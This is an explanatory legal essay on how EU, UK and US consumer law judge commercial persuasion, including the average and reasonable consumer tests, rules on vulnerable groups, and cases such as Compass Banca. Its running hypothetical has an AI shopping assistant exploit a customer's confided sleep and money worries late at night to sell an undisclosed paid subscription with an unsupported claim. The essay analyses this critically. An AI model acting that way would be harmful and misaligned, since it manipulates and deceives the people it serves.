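# Average and vulnerable consumers in law, and AI systems that persuade

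## How consumer law tests commercial influence

Consumer protection law governs dealings between businesses and people who buy things for private use. Its rules on commercial influence cover what a seller may say, leave out or do to bring about a sale. In the European Union, the main law on this is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD. The United States relies largely on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, and the United Kingdom on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

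None of these laws forbids persuasion as such. The preamble to the UCPD accepts product placement, brand differentiation and incentives, which may influence people so long as they can still make an informed decision. It is hard to decide where acceptable influence ends. Courts usually do so by imagining a consumer rather than examining what the actual buyer thought. In EU and UK law this is the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In US deception law it is a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. EU and UK law also adapt the test for groups that a seller targets and for groups especially vulnerable to a practice.

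Testing an advertisement against an imagined typical buyer makes sense when thousands of people see it in the same form. Persuasive AI means an AI system whose conversation changes what people believe, choose or buy, whether by design or as a side effect. Such a system can word each message for one person and draw on what that person said last week. It is unclear how well the old tests work for it.

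### An invented example

Mara is a hypothetical customer of an online retailer whose AI shopping assistant keeps a record of earlier chats. Over three weeks, she has confided to it that she sleeps badly and worries about money. At one in the morning, the assistant recommends a sleep subscription at 40 euros a month and tells her that most people like her feel better within a week. It does not mention that the supplier pays for the recommendation. When Mara hesitates, the assistant brings up what she confided, and she subscribes.

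### The basic terms

Article 2 of the UCPD defines a consumer as a natural person acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession. Mara is a consumer because she is buying help with her own sleep. A trader is a person or firm acting for business purposes, or anyone acting in the trader's name or on its behalf. The retailer is plainly a trader, but the supplier and the company that built the underlying AI model are harder to classify.

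Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), a commercial practice is any act, omission or communication by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. It can occur before, during or after a sale. After adopting the directive in 2005, the European Parliament and Council extended the definition of "product" to include digital services and digital content, so an app subscription clearly counts. Recital 7 excludes communication that mainly serves other purposes, such as annual reports for investors. By the same logic, a chatbot that talked someone into a political opinion would fall outside the directive unless a trader's product was involved.

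Most of the later argument depends on the concept of a transactional decision, which is any decision by a consumer about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to use a contractual right. A decision to do nothing also counts. Regulators and courts read the term broadly. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in its guidance *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), gives as examples the decisions to visit a shop, click through on a website and agree to a sales presentation, whether or not a purchase follows. According to *The Perfect Match?* (2025), an article on how EU consumer law and data protection law fit together, the Berlin Court of Appeals treated a consumer's decision to provide personal data for personalised advertising as transactional. If that is right, Mara may have made several such decisions before she paid anything.

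Professional diligence is the skill and care that a trader may reasonably be expected to show towards consumers. It is measured against honest market practice in the trader's field, the general principle of good faith, or both. In an established trade, a court can look at what decent firms do. Selling through an AI system that remembers what consumers confide in it is too new to have much settled practice, so courts will probably have to rely more on good faith.

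### The order of the tests in the UCPD

Article 5 sets out a general prohibition, followed by specific rules. In practice, it makes sense to start with the most specific rules and work back to the general prohibition.

The test begins with Annex I of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. If a practice matches an entry, nobody has to show that it changed, or could have changed, any consumer's decision. The 2005 list had 31 entries. Some describe crude tricks, such as announcing a closing-down sale with no plan to close. Others are closer to what a sales chatbot might produce. A trader may not falsely state that an offer is about to end in order to force a quick decision, falsely claim that a product cures an illness or dysfunction, or explicitly tell a consumer that the trader's livelihood depends on the sale.

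The legislature has since lengthened the list. The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)*, as consolidated in May 2022, bans fake consumer reviews and search results that conceal a payment for higher placement. Further amendments, on sustainable consumption, have applied since 27 September 2026, according to the European Commission.

Only the EU legislature can change Annex I, and only the practices listed there are banned without case-by-case assessment. The UCPD generally prevents member states from setting stricter rules as well as weaker ones. A national parliament could not simply add night-time selling by chatbot to the list to protect consumers' money, although it has more freedom to regulate financial services and real estate and to protect health and safety.

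A practice that is not on the list may still be misleading. Under Article 6, a message misleads if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though each statement in it is correct. The deception must concern one of the subjects listed in the article, which include the product's benefits, the results to expect from using it, its price, and the motives for the commercial practice. Article 7 covers omissions. A trader breaches it by leaving out material information that the average consumer needs, by hiding or blurring that information or giving it too late, or by failing to identify a message's commercial intent when it is not already clear from the context.

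Articles 8 and 9 cover aggressive practices, which significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct through harassment, coercion or undue influence. A practice can be aggressive even if the trader says nothing false. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without using or threatening force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Under Article 9, courts consider the timing, location, nature and persistence of the practice. They also consider threatening or abusive language, threats of illegal action, burdensome obstacles to leaving a contract, and the trader's deliberate use of a misfortune or circumstance it knows about that is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

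Whatever slips past these rules may still fall under the general clause in Article 5(2), which has two conditions, and both must hold:

- The practice is contrary to the requirements of professional diligence.
- It materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer whom it reaches, or of the average member of a group if the trader directs it at that group.

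A commercial practice materially distorts behaviour when it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. The tests for misleading and aggressive practices contain no general condition about diligence, so a court that finds a practice misleading need not consider whether the trader was diligent. A trader who took every reasonable care has still broken the rule.

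Outside Annex I, every test for an unfair practice depends on whether the average consumer would have decided differently without the practice. A likely effect is enough. Article 11 requires that courts or authorities be able to stop a practice without proof of actual loss, or of intention or negligence by the trader. Recital 18 adds that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test", which leaves national judges to work out the typical reaction. An authority can therefore act before anyone has complained and without a survey of real buyers, but the outcome depends heavily on how the judge pictures the consumer.

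### Deception and unfairness in US law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is much shorter than the UCPD. It prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and leaves most of the detail to the courts and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it. Deception and unfairness are separate wrongs, each with its own test.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It is material if it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product.

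In 1994, Congress wrote a test for unfairness into the Act. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid themselves and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Even a truthful practice can meet this test. The law against deception does not require weighing harm against benefits.

American and European rules mostly lead to the same result for plain falsehoods. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) crawled about 11,000 shopping websites for dark patterns, interface designs that lead users to choices they would not otherwise make. Some of the designs it found made false statements to shoppers, and the researchers considered these unlawful under both Section 5 and the UCPD.

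US and EU law differ in how they treat pressure. Section 5 has no category for aggressive practices and no equivalent of undue influence. If a seller tells the truth but uses a buyer's fears to pressure them, the FTC has to argue unfairness, which means identifying a substantial injury and explaining why the buyer could not have avoided it. An EU authority can argue directly that the pressure impaired the buyer's choice. Both arguments are difficult to make, but they require different evidence.

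### The UK's version

British law in this area comes from the UCPD, which the UK implemented through regulations in 2008. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced those regulations for practices from 6 April 2025. The CMA tells traders in *Unfair commercial practices* that they can generally expect the same or similar requirements as before.

The layout is similar to the EU's. Schedule 20 lists 32 practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Sections 226 and 227 cover misleading actions and omissions, section 228 covers aggressive practices, and section 229 covers failures of professional diligence. As in the EU, a practice under any of these four sections is unlawful only if it is likely to cause the average consumer to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken.

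Some of the differences between the Act and the UCPD matter for a shopping assistant. The Act requires traders to include certain information in an invitation to purchase, which is roughly an offer that gives the product and its price. Under section 230, omitting any of that information is always unfair, whereas under the UCPD the omission is unlawful only if it is likely to change a buyer's decision. The UK definition of a commercial practice also expressly covers a trader's promotion of another trader's product, which fits what the retailer does in Mara's case fairly well. The CMA counts each act or omission as a practice, so one message in a private chat is enough for the Act to apply.

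### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed replacing the UCPD with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), COM(2026) 1100. A directive like the UCPD works through national legislation, whereas a regulation applies directly in every member state, so a single text would replace 27 national ones. One reason the Commission gives is that the current framework predates personalisation, influencer marketing and subscription-based digital services.

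The proposed DFA would repeal the entire UCPD but retain the substance of its general clause, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and its Annex I list. It would also add rules on dark patterns, influencer marketing, unfair personalisation, addictive design and several other digital practices.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted the day after the proposal was published. Under Article 40 of the proposal, the new rules would apply 12 months after entry into force, but that date can't be known until negotiations finish. Until the rules apply, courts and authorities in the EU will keep applying the UCPD.

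The proposal's definition of a transactional decision bears directly on conversational AI. According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Article 3(3) clarifies that continuing to use a service is such a decision. The UCPD's definition lists buying, paying, keeping, disposing and using contractual rights, but does not mention time or attention. Esposito and Ferreira argued in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* (2024) that the existing wording is already broad enough that an interface meets the transactional decision test if it uses data about its users to keep them online longer than they would otherwise stay. The proposal would write that reading into the text. Sibony and colleagues present it as one of several interpretations of the UCPD that the Commission is now consolidating. Esposito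 co-wrote both papers, so they are not two independent opinions on what current law means, and a court could still interpret it more narrowly.

If the legislature adopts Article 3(3), a trader whose assistant keeps someone chatting late at night will have influenced a protected decision even if that person buys nothing. The trader would be in breach only if the practice appeared on the list of banned practices, was misleading or aggressive, breached one of the new digital rules or failed the general clause. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal as a whole gives consumers a high level of protection where AI agents are concerned.

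### The legal questions in Mara's case

Mara's purchase took a few minutes, and it raises questions under nearly every rule above.

- Through whose eyes should a court read the assistant's messages: those of the average consumer, of the average person who sleeps badly or is short of money, or of Mara herself?
- Do bad sleep and money worries make her a vulnerable consumer in the legal sense, and does the retailer's record of her chats mean that it could foresee this?
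- What does "most people like her feel better within a week" claim, and what evidence must the retailer have for it?
- Is it obvious from the setting that a retailer's assistant is selling? If so, does that excuse silence about the supplier's payment? Does the ban on undisclosed payments in search results reach a recommendation made in conversation?
- Does knowledge of someone's confidences give a trader a position of power over her? Did the assistant apply pressure when it brought them up at that hour, or did it merely give relevant advice?
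- Under US law, is 40 euros a month a substantial injury, and could Mara reasonably have avoided it by closing the chat?
- Suppose every statement was true and the payment disclosed. Would the use of what she confided still be wrong, perhaps as manipulation, and which rule would cover it?
- Which of her decisions counts: telling the assistant about her nights, staying in the conversation, subscribing, or letting the subscription run for another month?
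- Who answers for the messages, given that the retailer runs the assistant, the supplier pays for the recommendation and another company may have built the model?
- How could Mara or an authority prove what the assistant wrote and that it made a difference, and what could she get back?

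## The average consumer and the reasonable consumer

A court judging what the assistant wrote to Mara would first have to decide how much care to expect of the reader. Under both EU and US law, the standard is an imagined consumer who takes reasonable care, regardless of whether Mara herself understood the offer. When people interpret a message differently, an EU court looks for one typical reaction, while the FTC can act on a misreading that only a minority share.

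### A benchmark from trade law

The concept of the average consumer comes from disputes about trade between EU member states, not from research on how people shop. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace it to the 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* ruling by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Germany had barred a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol. The Court thought a label stating the strength would protect buyers well enough. Lawyers call this preference for informing consumers over banning products the information paradigm.

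The average consumer standard clashed with how German judges thought about advertising. According to Duivenvoorde (2013), in *The Protection of Vulnerable Consumers under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive*, they commonly pictured a consumer who looks at things superficially and is generally uncritical. *Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice*, an article giving a German view, calls this consumer a "helpless, debilitated, immature creature" who bears little resemblance to actual Germans.

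The kind of consumer the law imagined mattered for trade. Almost any unfamiliar label will confuse someone who barely glances at it, so a country that protects such people can keep out many foreign goods. It can justify far fewer bans if the law expects buyers to read labels.

### The six-grain eggs

The Court of Justice's *Case C-210/96* (1998), known as *Gut Springenheide*, began with a German company that sold eggs as "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs". The six cereals made up 60% of the hens' feed, and a slip in each pack praised the feed's effect on the eggs. In July 1989, after several warnings, the local food inspectors told the company to remove the description and the slip, and its director later had to pay a fine.

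Two German courts ruled against the company. The appeal court found that the packs were likely to mislead a significant proportion of consumers, who would think that the hens ate nothing but the six cereals and that the eggs had special qualities. The company objected that the court had no expert opinion to support this.

Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice how to read the EU's egg-marketing rules, which allowed promotional statements unless they were likely to mislead the purchaser. It asked whether judges must find out what actual buyers expect, if necessary through a representative survey, or whether "the purchaser" is a legal construct that judges can interpret without asking anyone. It also asked whether, if actual expectations counted, a particular percentage of consumers would settle the matter.

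The Court of Justice mostly treated the average consumer as a legal construct. In earlier cases, it had decided without a poll or an expert's report what an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" would expect. It held that national courts should generally be able to do the same. A court that has particular difficulty judging whether a statement is misleading may still order a survey or an expert's report as guidance, if its national law allows that. The Court did not set the percentage of consumers who must be misled to justify a ban, so each national court has to determine it under its own law.

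The Court left the national court to decide whether the egg packs were misleading. In this kind of procedure, the Court interprets EU law and the national court applies that interpretation to the facts.

The court still left some role for counting consumers. It recalled a 1992 ruling about imported cars that a dealer advertised as new although they were already registered. In that ruling, it had told the national judge to consider whether knowing about the registration would have deterred a significant number of consumers from buying. A survey could help to estimate that number.

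Later rulings mostly favoured sellers. In *Case C-465/98*, the Court of Justice held that the label "naturally pure" on a strawberry jam was not liable to mislead an average consumer, even though the jam contained the gelling agent pectin and traces of lead, cadmium and pesticides. In *Case C-303/97*, about a brand name for sparkling wine, the Court held that a risk of confusion alone was not enough to ban the name. The name had to be likely to mislead the consumers concerned and so affect their economic behaviour.

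### Recital 18 and the national judge

When the EU legislature adopted the UCPD in 2005, it put the Court's formula into recital 18. Under the recital, the benchmark is a notional, typical consumer, and courts should take social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. Because the test is not statistical, national judges work out the typical reaction themselves, guided by the Court's case law.

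The reference to language and culture matters in practice. In a dispute about a firming cream sold with the word "lifting", the Court left the German judge to consider whether German buyers understood the word differently from buyers elsewhere. An English-language survey would have helped little with that question. Similarly, if a retailer runs one shopping assistant in several countries, the same sentence, translated literally, could be lawful in one country and misleading in another.

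Leaving the decision to the national judge, or to the authority that handles the case first, saves the cost of a survey but makes cases harder to predict. Judges read documents carefully for a living, so they could easily overestimate how closely other people read the terms of a subscription.

### *Compass Banca*

An Italian case gave the Court of Justice its clearest opportunity to say whether the average consumer has ordinary human weaknesses. According to *Sag C-646/22* (2024), the Danish text of the judgment, the lender Compass Banca offered personal loans together with insurance from January 2015 to July 2018. The policies covered risks not necessarily connected with the loans. Customers could take a loan without the insurance, but the bank presented both offers together and they signed both contracts at the same time.

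The Italian competition authority, the AGCM, thought that this pushed people into buying insurance. It asked the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank considered that disproportionate and offered instead to contact customers a week after they signed, to check that they still wanted the policy, and to cover the premium for that week. The AGCM rejected the offer. In November 2019 it found the practice aggressive, prohibited it and fined the bank 4.7 million euros. The bank lost in a regional court and appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court.

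The Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer is simply *homo economicus*, the fully rational buyer of classical economics, or a person with bounded rationality. According to the theory of bounded rationality, people have limited attention and memory, often decide without all the information they need, and change their preferences depending on how someone presents the options (the framing effect). The bank's customers might have believed they had to take the insurance because the two offers came together.

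An advocate general, who advises the Court but cannot bind it, gave an opinion before the Court ruled. In *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, Emiliou (2024) concluded that the average consumer need not be *homo economicus*. "Reasonably" observant does not mean perfectly observant, and the EU would hardly have needed the UCPD if consumers always acted rationally. Emiliou thought judges could sometimes treat the average consumer as unable to make an informed decision about a product, such as one that people tend to buy compulsively or under emotional stress. That might well include a sleep subscription offered at one in the morning.

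The Court reached a similar result in more cautious terms, without mentioning *homo economicus* in its answer. The blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) goes through the Court's reasoning paragraph by paragraph. A "reasonably well-informed" person knows what any consumer can be presumed to know. This does not include details of the particular transaction, so buyers do not have to search for facts the trader must disclose. A "reasonably observant and circumspect" person can still have cognitive biases. The Court cited earlier cases in which it had accepted that attention varies with the type of product and that people may be unable to follow the details of a technical offer.

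It then added that the risk of a bias makes a practice unfair only if it is duly established that, in the particular circumstances, the practice would affect the consent of a reasonably attentive person enough to materially distort that person's behaviour. The authority must establish this, since, as Emiliou noted, the trader does not have to prove that its practice is fair.

Presenting a loan and an unrelated insurance policy together is not on the UCPD's list of banned practices, so no court can treat it as unfair in all circumstances. The Court also held that framing, even if it is likely to create a bias, does not in itself involve the pressure that undue influence requires. The joint offer could still be misleading if it led customers to believe they could not get the loan without the insurance. On this point the Court mentioned the borrower's need for money, the complexity of the contracts,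 the simultaneous offers and the short time for accepting them, but it left the final assessment to the Italian court.

The Court accepted the seven-day interval in principle. An authority may not impose such a delay on traders generally as a precaution, but it may order a trader whose practice it has found unfair to give customers time to think, unless an equally effective measure would interfere less with the trader's business.

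Hinrichs and De Hert call the judgment a very cautious adaptation. The Court had already recognised in a food case that a list of ingredients may not correct a false impression given by the picture on the packaging. In *Compass Banca* it accepted for the first time, in general terms, that biases can affect the average consumer. Hinrichs and De Hert also think the threshold is high, and they expect courts in different countries to disagree about when it is met. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, also approves of the ruling only in part, but believes it allows courts to change how they construct the model.

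### Does behavioural evidence refute the benchmark?

Critics usually argue that the law assumes a buyer who gathers the relevant information and acts on it sensibly, although psychologists have shown that real buyers often don't. On this view, a test of how selling affects consumers should fit the way consumers behave, so the current test is wrong and protects people too little. Hinrichs and De Hert cite Incardona and Poncibò (2007) for the concern that the benchmark makes too little allowance for cognitive biases.

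The critics' description of the law is only partly right, and they have a better case against some applications of the benchmark than against its wording. The Commission's guidance, which Emiliou quotes, excludes only the "very credulous, naive or cursory consumer" from protection, so consumers can be quite inattentive and still be protected. But courts don't always apply the standard so generously. In *Deroo-Blanquart*, a case about computers sold with pre-installed software, the Court suggested that a trader may meet the requirement of fairness particularly by giving consumers correct information. Emiliou read this as one relevant circumstance among others, but a less sympathetic judge could read it as a reason to end the inquiry once the trader has given that information.

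Psychologists' findings about human reasoning are less controversial. Hinrichs and De Hert describe cognitive biases as systematic errors that even competent people make. This matters for the law because an error that nearly everyone makes isn't carelessness. If most people miss a box that the trader has already ticked, someone who misses it is behaving like a typical consumer.

A general finding about framing can be hard to apply to a particular case. Suppose that 30 out of 100 borrowers buy insurance when a bank offers it a week after the loan, and 38 out of 100 when the bank offers the loan and insurance together. These figures are invented, but a difference of this size would be a real effect and worth a lot of money to the bank. Yet the presentation may have changed the choice of only about eight people in 100. An economist would say that framing works, but a lawyer could still argue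 that it did not distort the typical consumer's behaviour, because most borrowers would have made the same choice either way. *Compass Banca* gives national judges no guidance on how to resolve this.

The deeper disagreement is about whether the test should match real behaviour at all. *Who is the average consumer?* argues that it should not be reduced to an empirical exercise, even one aided by behavioural science and AI, because judges are deciding how much protection consumers should have. Recital 18 partly supports this. "Reasonably" expresses an expectation of consumers, and the reference to proportionality suggests that judges should weigh protection against the burden it places on trade. But the recital also refers to a "typical reaction", which is a question of fact that a judge can get wrong.

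The average consumer standard seems to work like the reasonable driver standard in road accident cases. Courts ask what a reasonable driver would have done, and statistics about bad driving do not refute that standard. But a court that expected drivers to brake within a tenth of a second would be making a factual mistake, because no amount of care makes that possible. Similarly, the law sets the level of care expected of consumers, and evidence helps to show what a person taking that care would notice, understand and do. Behavioural research can therefore overturn a judge's assumption that attentive people read the small print, but it cannot settle how much inattention the law should protect.

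Critics can fairly reply that judges who need no evidence will often rely on their own habits. *Compass Banca* lets judges consider biases but does not require them to commission research. The blog post objects instead that focusing on biases misses the social side of choice. A borrower who urgently needs cash may accept unwanted insurance without making an error of reasoning. Some scholars would go further and treat all consumers in digital markets as vulnerable, which the Court did not do.

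### The reasonable consumer in the United States

The FTC (1983) set out the American standard in its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to the chairman of a congressional committee that summarised decades of decisions by the agency and the courts. Two commissioners dissented. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 24 Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, a statement had previously needed only a "capacity to deceive" to count as deceptive, and one appeals court had included "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous" in the public that the law protects. Critics feared that the new wording would make deception harder to prove.

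The statement's test for deception has three elements. The seller must have said, done or left out something that would probably mislead the consumer. The FTC judges it from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances or, if the seller targets a group, a reasonable member of that group. It must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

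The FTC judges whether a message is likely to mislead by the overall impression it makes. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. The FTC doesn't have to show that the message actually deceived anyone. The wording of an express claim establishes its meaning, and the FTC can often work out an implied claim by reading the advertisement. Where it can't, it requires outside evidence, such as expert opinion, consumer testimony or a survey. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed the goods were handmade by Alaskans.

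The requirement of reasonableness protects sellers from liability for odd misunderstandings. The FTC's example, taken from one of its 1963 decisions, is that a baker outside Denmark may sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Sellers may also exaggerate somewhat, provided ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. The FTC did not allow this for a television antenna sold as an "electronic miracle", because the rest of the advertising encouraged people to believe the claim.

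If an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. In an endnote, the FTC added that a material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", but it gave no percentage. The misled consumers must be reasonable, but they don't have to be typical, as they would under recital 18. If the seller intended the false meaning, the FTC presumes that consumers who understood it that way were reasonable.

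Materiality is often easy to show. The FTC presumes that express claims are material and is likely to presume the same of information about cost, safety or how well a product works, though it will consider a seller's evidence to the contrary. It treats injury and materiality as the same concept, since consumers who would have chosen differently without the deception have been injured.

The FTC attached the statement to its decision in *In the Matter of Cliffdale Associates, Inc., et al.* (1984), a case about a valve that was supposed to save petrol. The FTC's order barred the sellers from presenting the valve as a new invention or as something almost every car needed.

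### A survey of 1,000 people

Suppose the retailer shows every website visitor the same "First month free" banner for the sleep subscription. Smaller text at the bottom of the page gives the price of 40 euros a month and a minimum term of six months. A consumer group shows the page to 1,000 people, and 180 of them think they can cancel after the free month and pay nothing. In fact, they would owe 200 euros for the other five months.

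The result is 18%. If the sample is random, the usual margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 16% and 20%. Some people would misread any version of the page, however. Suppose the group shows another 1,000 people a page with the minimum term in the banner, and 60 of them still get it wrong. The placement of the text could then explain about 12 of the 18 percentage points.

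An EU court could decide the case without these figures. It could look at the page and find that a reasonably observant person would miss the minimum term, or that anyone signing up for a subscription would check for one. If it found this difficult, it could use the survey as guidance, as the Court of Justice allowed in the egg case. The retailer would argue that the typical reaction was to understand the offer, since 820 people did. The consumer group would answer that the test isn't statistical and that the 180 acted as attentive shoppers do when they trusted a prominent statement about price. Courts in two member states could reach different results on the same 18%. A judge who takes "typical" literally would probably find the figure insufficient on its own, but one who already suspected that the layout was misleading could treat it as confirmation.

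The court would also need to consider whether the misunderstanding affected people's decisions. If 120 of the 180 told the researchers that they would have subscribed anyway, the misunderstanding would have changed the decisions of only 60 people, or 6% of the sample, and the retailer would have a much stronger case.

The FTC would have an easier case. The retailer could not defend itself by pointing to the 820 people who understood the offer if the other reading was also reasonable, and relying on a headline about price is hardly like the mistake about Danish pastry. Either figure, 18% or 12%, looks like a significant minority. Because the mistake concerns cost, the FTC would probably presume that it was material, and the retailer would have to bring up the 120 people who said they didn't mind. The FTC might not need the survey at all, given its view of small print that contradicts a headline.

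In a US court, much depends on who is suing. A competitor can bring a false-advertising claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. If an advertisement is literally false, the competitor generally doesn't have to prove how people understood it. "First month free" is literally true, so the competitor would normally have to show, usually with a survey, that the banner misleads a substantial part of its audience. The retailer's lawyers would then attack the sample, the wording of the questions and any lack of a control group. Courts have no fixed threshold and have sometimes accepted figures of around this size, though 12% would be a weaker basis than 18%.

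Consumers cannot sue under the Lanham Act, so they usually rely on state laws. Under many of these laws, the test is whether the advertising is likely to deceive a reasonable consumer. The survey would help consumers, but a judge who thought no reasonable person could overlook the minimum term might still dismiss the claim.

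## Vulnerable consumers and targeted groups

Even if a judge decides that the average consumer would see through the assistant's promise of better sleep within a week, the UCPD may still require the judge to consider how a poor sleeper would take it. Article 5(2)(b) applies if the trader directs a practice at a particular group. Article 5(3) applies if a practice is likely to distort the decisions of an especially vulnerable group in a way the trader could foresee, even if the trader was addressing the general public. The two provisions are easy to confuse because both replace the average consumer with the average member of the group, but an authority has to prove different things under each.

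### Practices aimed at a group

The targeted-group test in Article 5(2)(b) depends on whom the trader addresses. Duivenvoorde gives the example of toy advertisements broadcast between children's programmes, which a court would judge from the point of view of the children watching. The group doesn't have to be weak in any way. A camera maker that advertises only to experienced photographers can assume more knowledge than one that advertises to the general public.

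Czech courts have applied similar reasoning to sick people. Ondrejová (2025), in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, describes two rulings from 2014. In the first, the Supreme Administrative Court held that any assessment of an advertisement targeting sick people must consider their weaker critical judgement about promised cures. In the second, it added that an average person with a disease is more likely to believe a claim about curing it than a healthy person is. A claim can therefore mislead its intended audience even if most of the population would not believe it.

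It is harder to say when a trader directs a practice at a group. Duivenvoorde leaves open how a court should treat a mixed audience, or an advertisement that reaches everyone although its maker intended it for one group. The retailer in Mara's case offers its assistant to all customers. But if the assistant recommends the sleep subscription mainly to people who have complained about sleeping badly, the retailer is in effect directing the offer at poor sleepers, even if no employee decided to. To prove this, an authority would have to compare Mara's conversation with what the assistant recommended to other customers.

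### The vulnerable group in Article 5(3)

The Commission's original proposal for the UCPD had no rule on vulnerable groups. According to Duivenvoorde, the legislature added one after the Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, warned that the average consumer standard would deprive the law of its protective character. The European Parliament shared that concern.

Article 5(3) applies only if the group is particularly vulnerable to the practice, or to the product behind it, because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. Ondrejová reads infirmity broadly to include depression, heart disease, pregnancy, addiction and grief. A Czech court accepted in 2015 that people arranging a loved one's funeral usually have much less capacity to make decisions. The Italian competition authority took account of people in pain in 1995, ten years before the UCPD.

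Ondrejová treats "credulous" as a neutral term for people who, for whatever reason, believe certain claims more readily. An example from the Commission's guidance is a trader who sells supposedly winning lottery tickets on a public website, knowing that the site will attract only credulous people, such as those in debt.

Lawyers disagree about whether the list of grounds is complete. Ondrejová argues that it is, because of its wording and because the UCPD generally stops member states from going further than its text. On this view, financial distress, unemployment and a lack of digital skills do not count on their own. In its 2021 guidance, which Ondrejová quotes, the Commission describes the grounds as "indicative only" and says they should cover "a wide range of situations". The guidance does not bind courts, but it has some support in recital 19 of the directive, which introduces the same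 grounds with "such as". Duivenvoorde also treats them as examples.

Ondrejová rejects unemployment as a ground for vulnerability but accepts that unemployed people may be credulous towards employment agencies, and that people in social hardship may be credulous towards creditors and financial advisers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about people who are short of money but no more credulous than anyone else.

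The group must also be clearly identifiable. Duivenvoorde notes that the article does not explain what this means or who must be able to identify the group. Ondrejová asks when childhood ends and old age begins, and whether cartoon characters in a chocolate advertisement are aimed at children or at anyone who likes chocolate. People who have told a retailer that they sleep badly may be easier to identify than the elderly, because the retailer can search its chat records for them.

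The trader must have been able to foresee the group's vulnerability, but need not have intended to exploit it. Because a few people will misunderstand even the most honest advertisement, a trader only has to take reasonable steps to work out whether a practice will affect a vulnerable group disproportionately and to limit that effect. A shop that puts the same leaflet through every door in town knows little about who will read it, but the retailer has a record of what Mara confided and would struggle to argue that it could not foresee her interest in a promise about sleep.

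Finally, the practice must be likely to distort the behaviour "only" of the vulnerable group. Duivenvoorde sees two ways to read this word. It may be a condition, so that the rule does not apply if the practice also affects other people, or it may just explain when a court should use the vulnerable group as its benchmark instead of the average consumer.

Suppose that 100,000 people see a claim about a sleep product, and 10,000 of them sleep badly. The claim misleads 6,000 of the poor sleepers (60%) and 9,000 of the others (10%). This looks like the kind of case the rule was made for, but under the strict reading of "only", Article 5(3) would not apply, because most of the people misled sleep well. Duivenvoorde thinks that reading is unlikely to be right, because the condition would be nearly impossible to meet and there is no clear reason for it.

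The article also exempts ordinary advertising exaggeration. Ondrejová's example is a slogan telling people to eat apples, which even vulnerable consumers won't take to mean they can stop seeing a doctor. The exemption probably wouldn't help the retailer much, since a claim that most people like Mara feel better within a week is fairly specific.

### Why authorities rarely need Article 5(3)

Duivenvoorde found it difficult to think of a clear case that Article 5(3) covers and the targeted-group test does not. If a trader aims at a vulnerable group, Article 5(2)(b) already applies, and the authority does not have to prove infirmity or foreseeability. If the practice would also mislead the average consumer, the authority does not need to rely on a special group. That leaves practices addressed to everyone that mainly affect vulnerable people, where the authority has to prove every element of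 Article 5(3), some of which are unclear.

The rulings that Ondrejová collects fit this explanation. The first Czech ruling on sick people concerned advertising aimed at them, so the targeted-group test would have been enough. Two of the Court of Justice rulings are not about the UCPD. *Buet*, on selling educational material to people trying to catch up on their schooling, dates from 1989. *McDonagh*, on a passenger stranded at an airport, concerned air passengers' rights.

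Courts also have good reason to be careful. Duivenvoorde warned that the wording of Article 5(3) could cover "practically everything or practically nothing". Almost any message will mislead a few especially trusting people, and mass advertising would become practically impossible if that were enough to make a message unlawful. Ondrejová's catalogue of vulnerable consumers shows how easily the category can grow to cover nearly every consumer. It includes people who buy in physical shops, partly because a Prague court thought that online shoppers were more cautious, but it also describes consumers as more vulnerable to hidden advertising on the internet.

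### The American and British rules

The FTC's 1983 statement on deception has a rule for targeted groups, such as children, older people and the terminally ill, but no close equivalent of Article 5(3). One of the FTC's examples is a cure marketed to terminally ill people, who may be especially ready to believe exaggerated claims. The rule can also help a seller with an expert audience, because the FTC would judge a drug advertisement directed at doctors by what doctors know.

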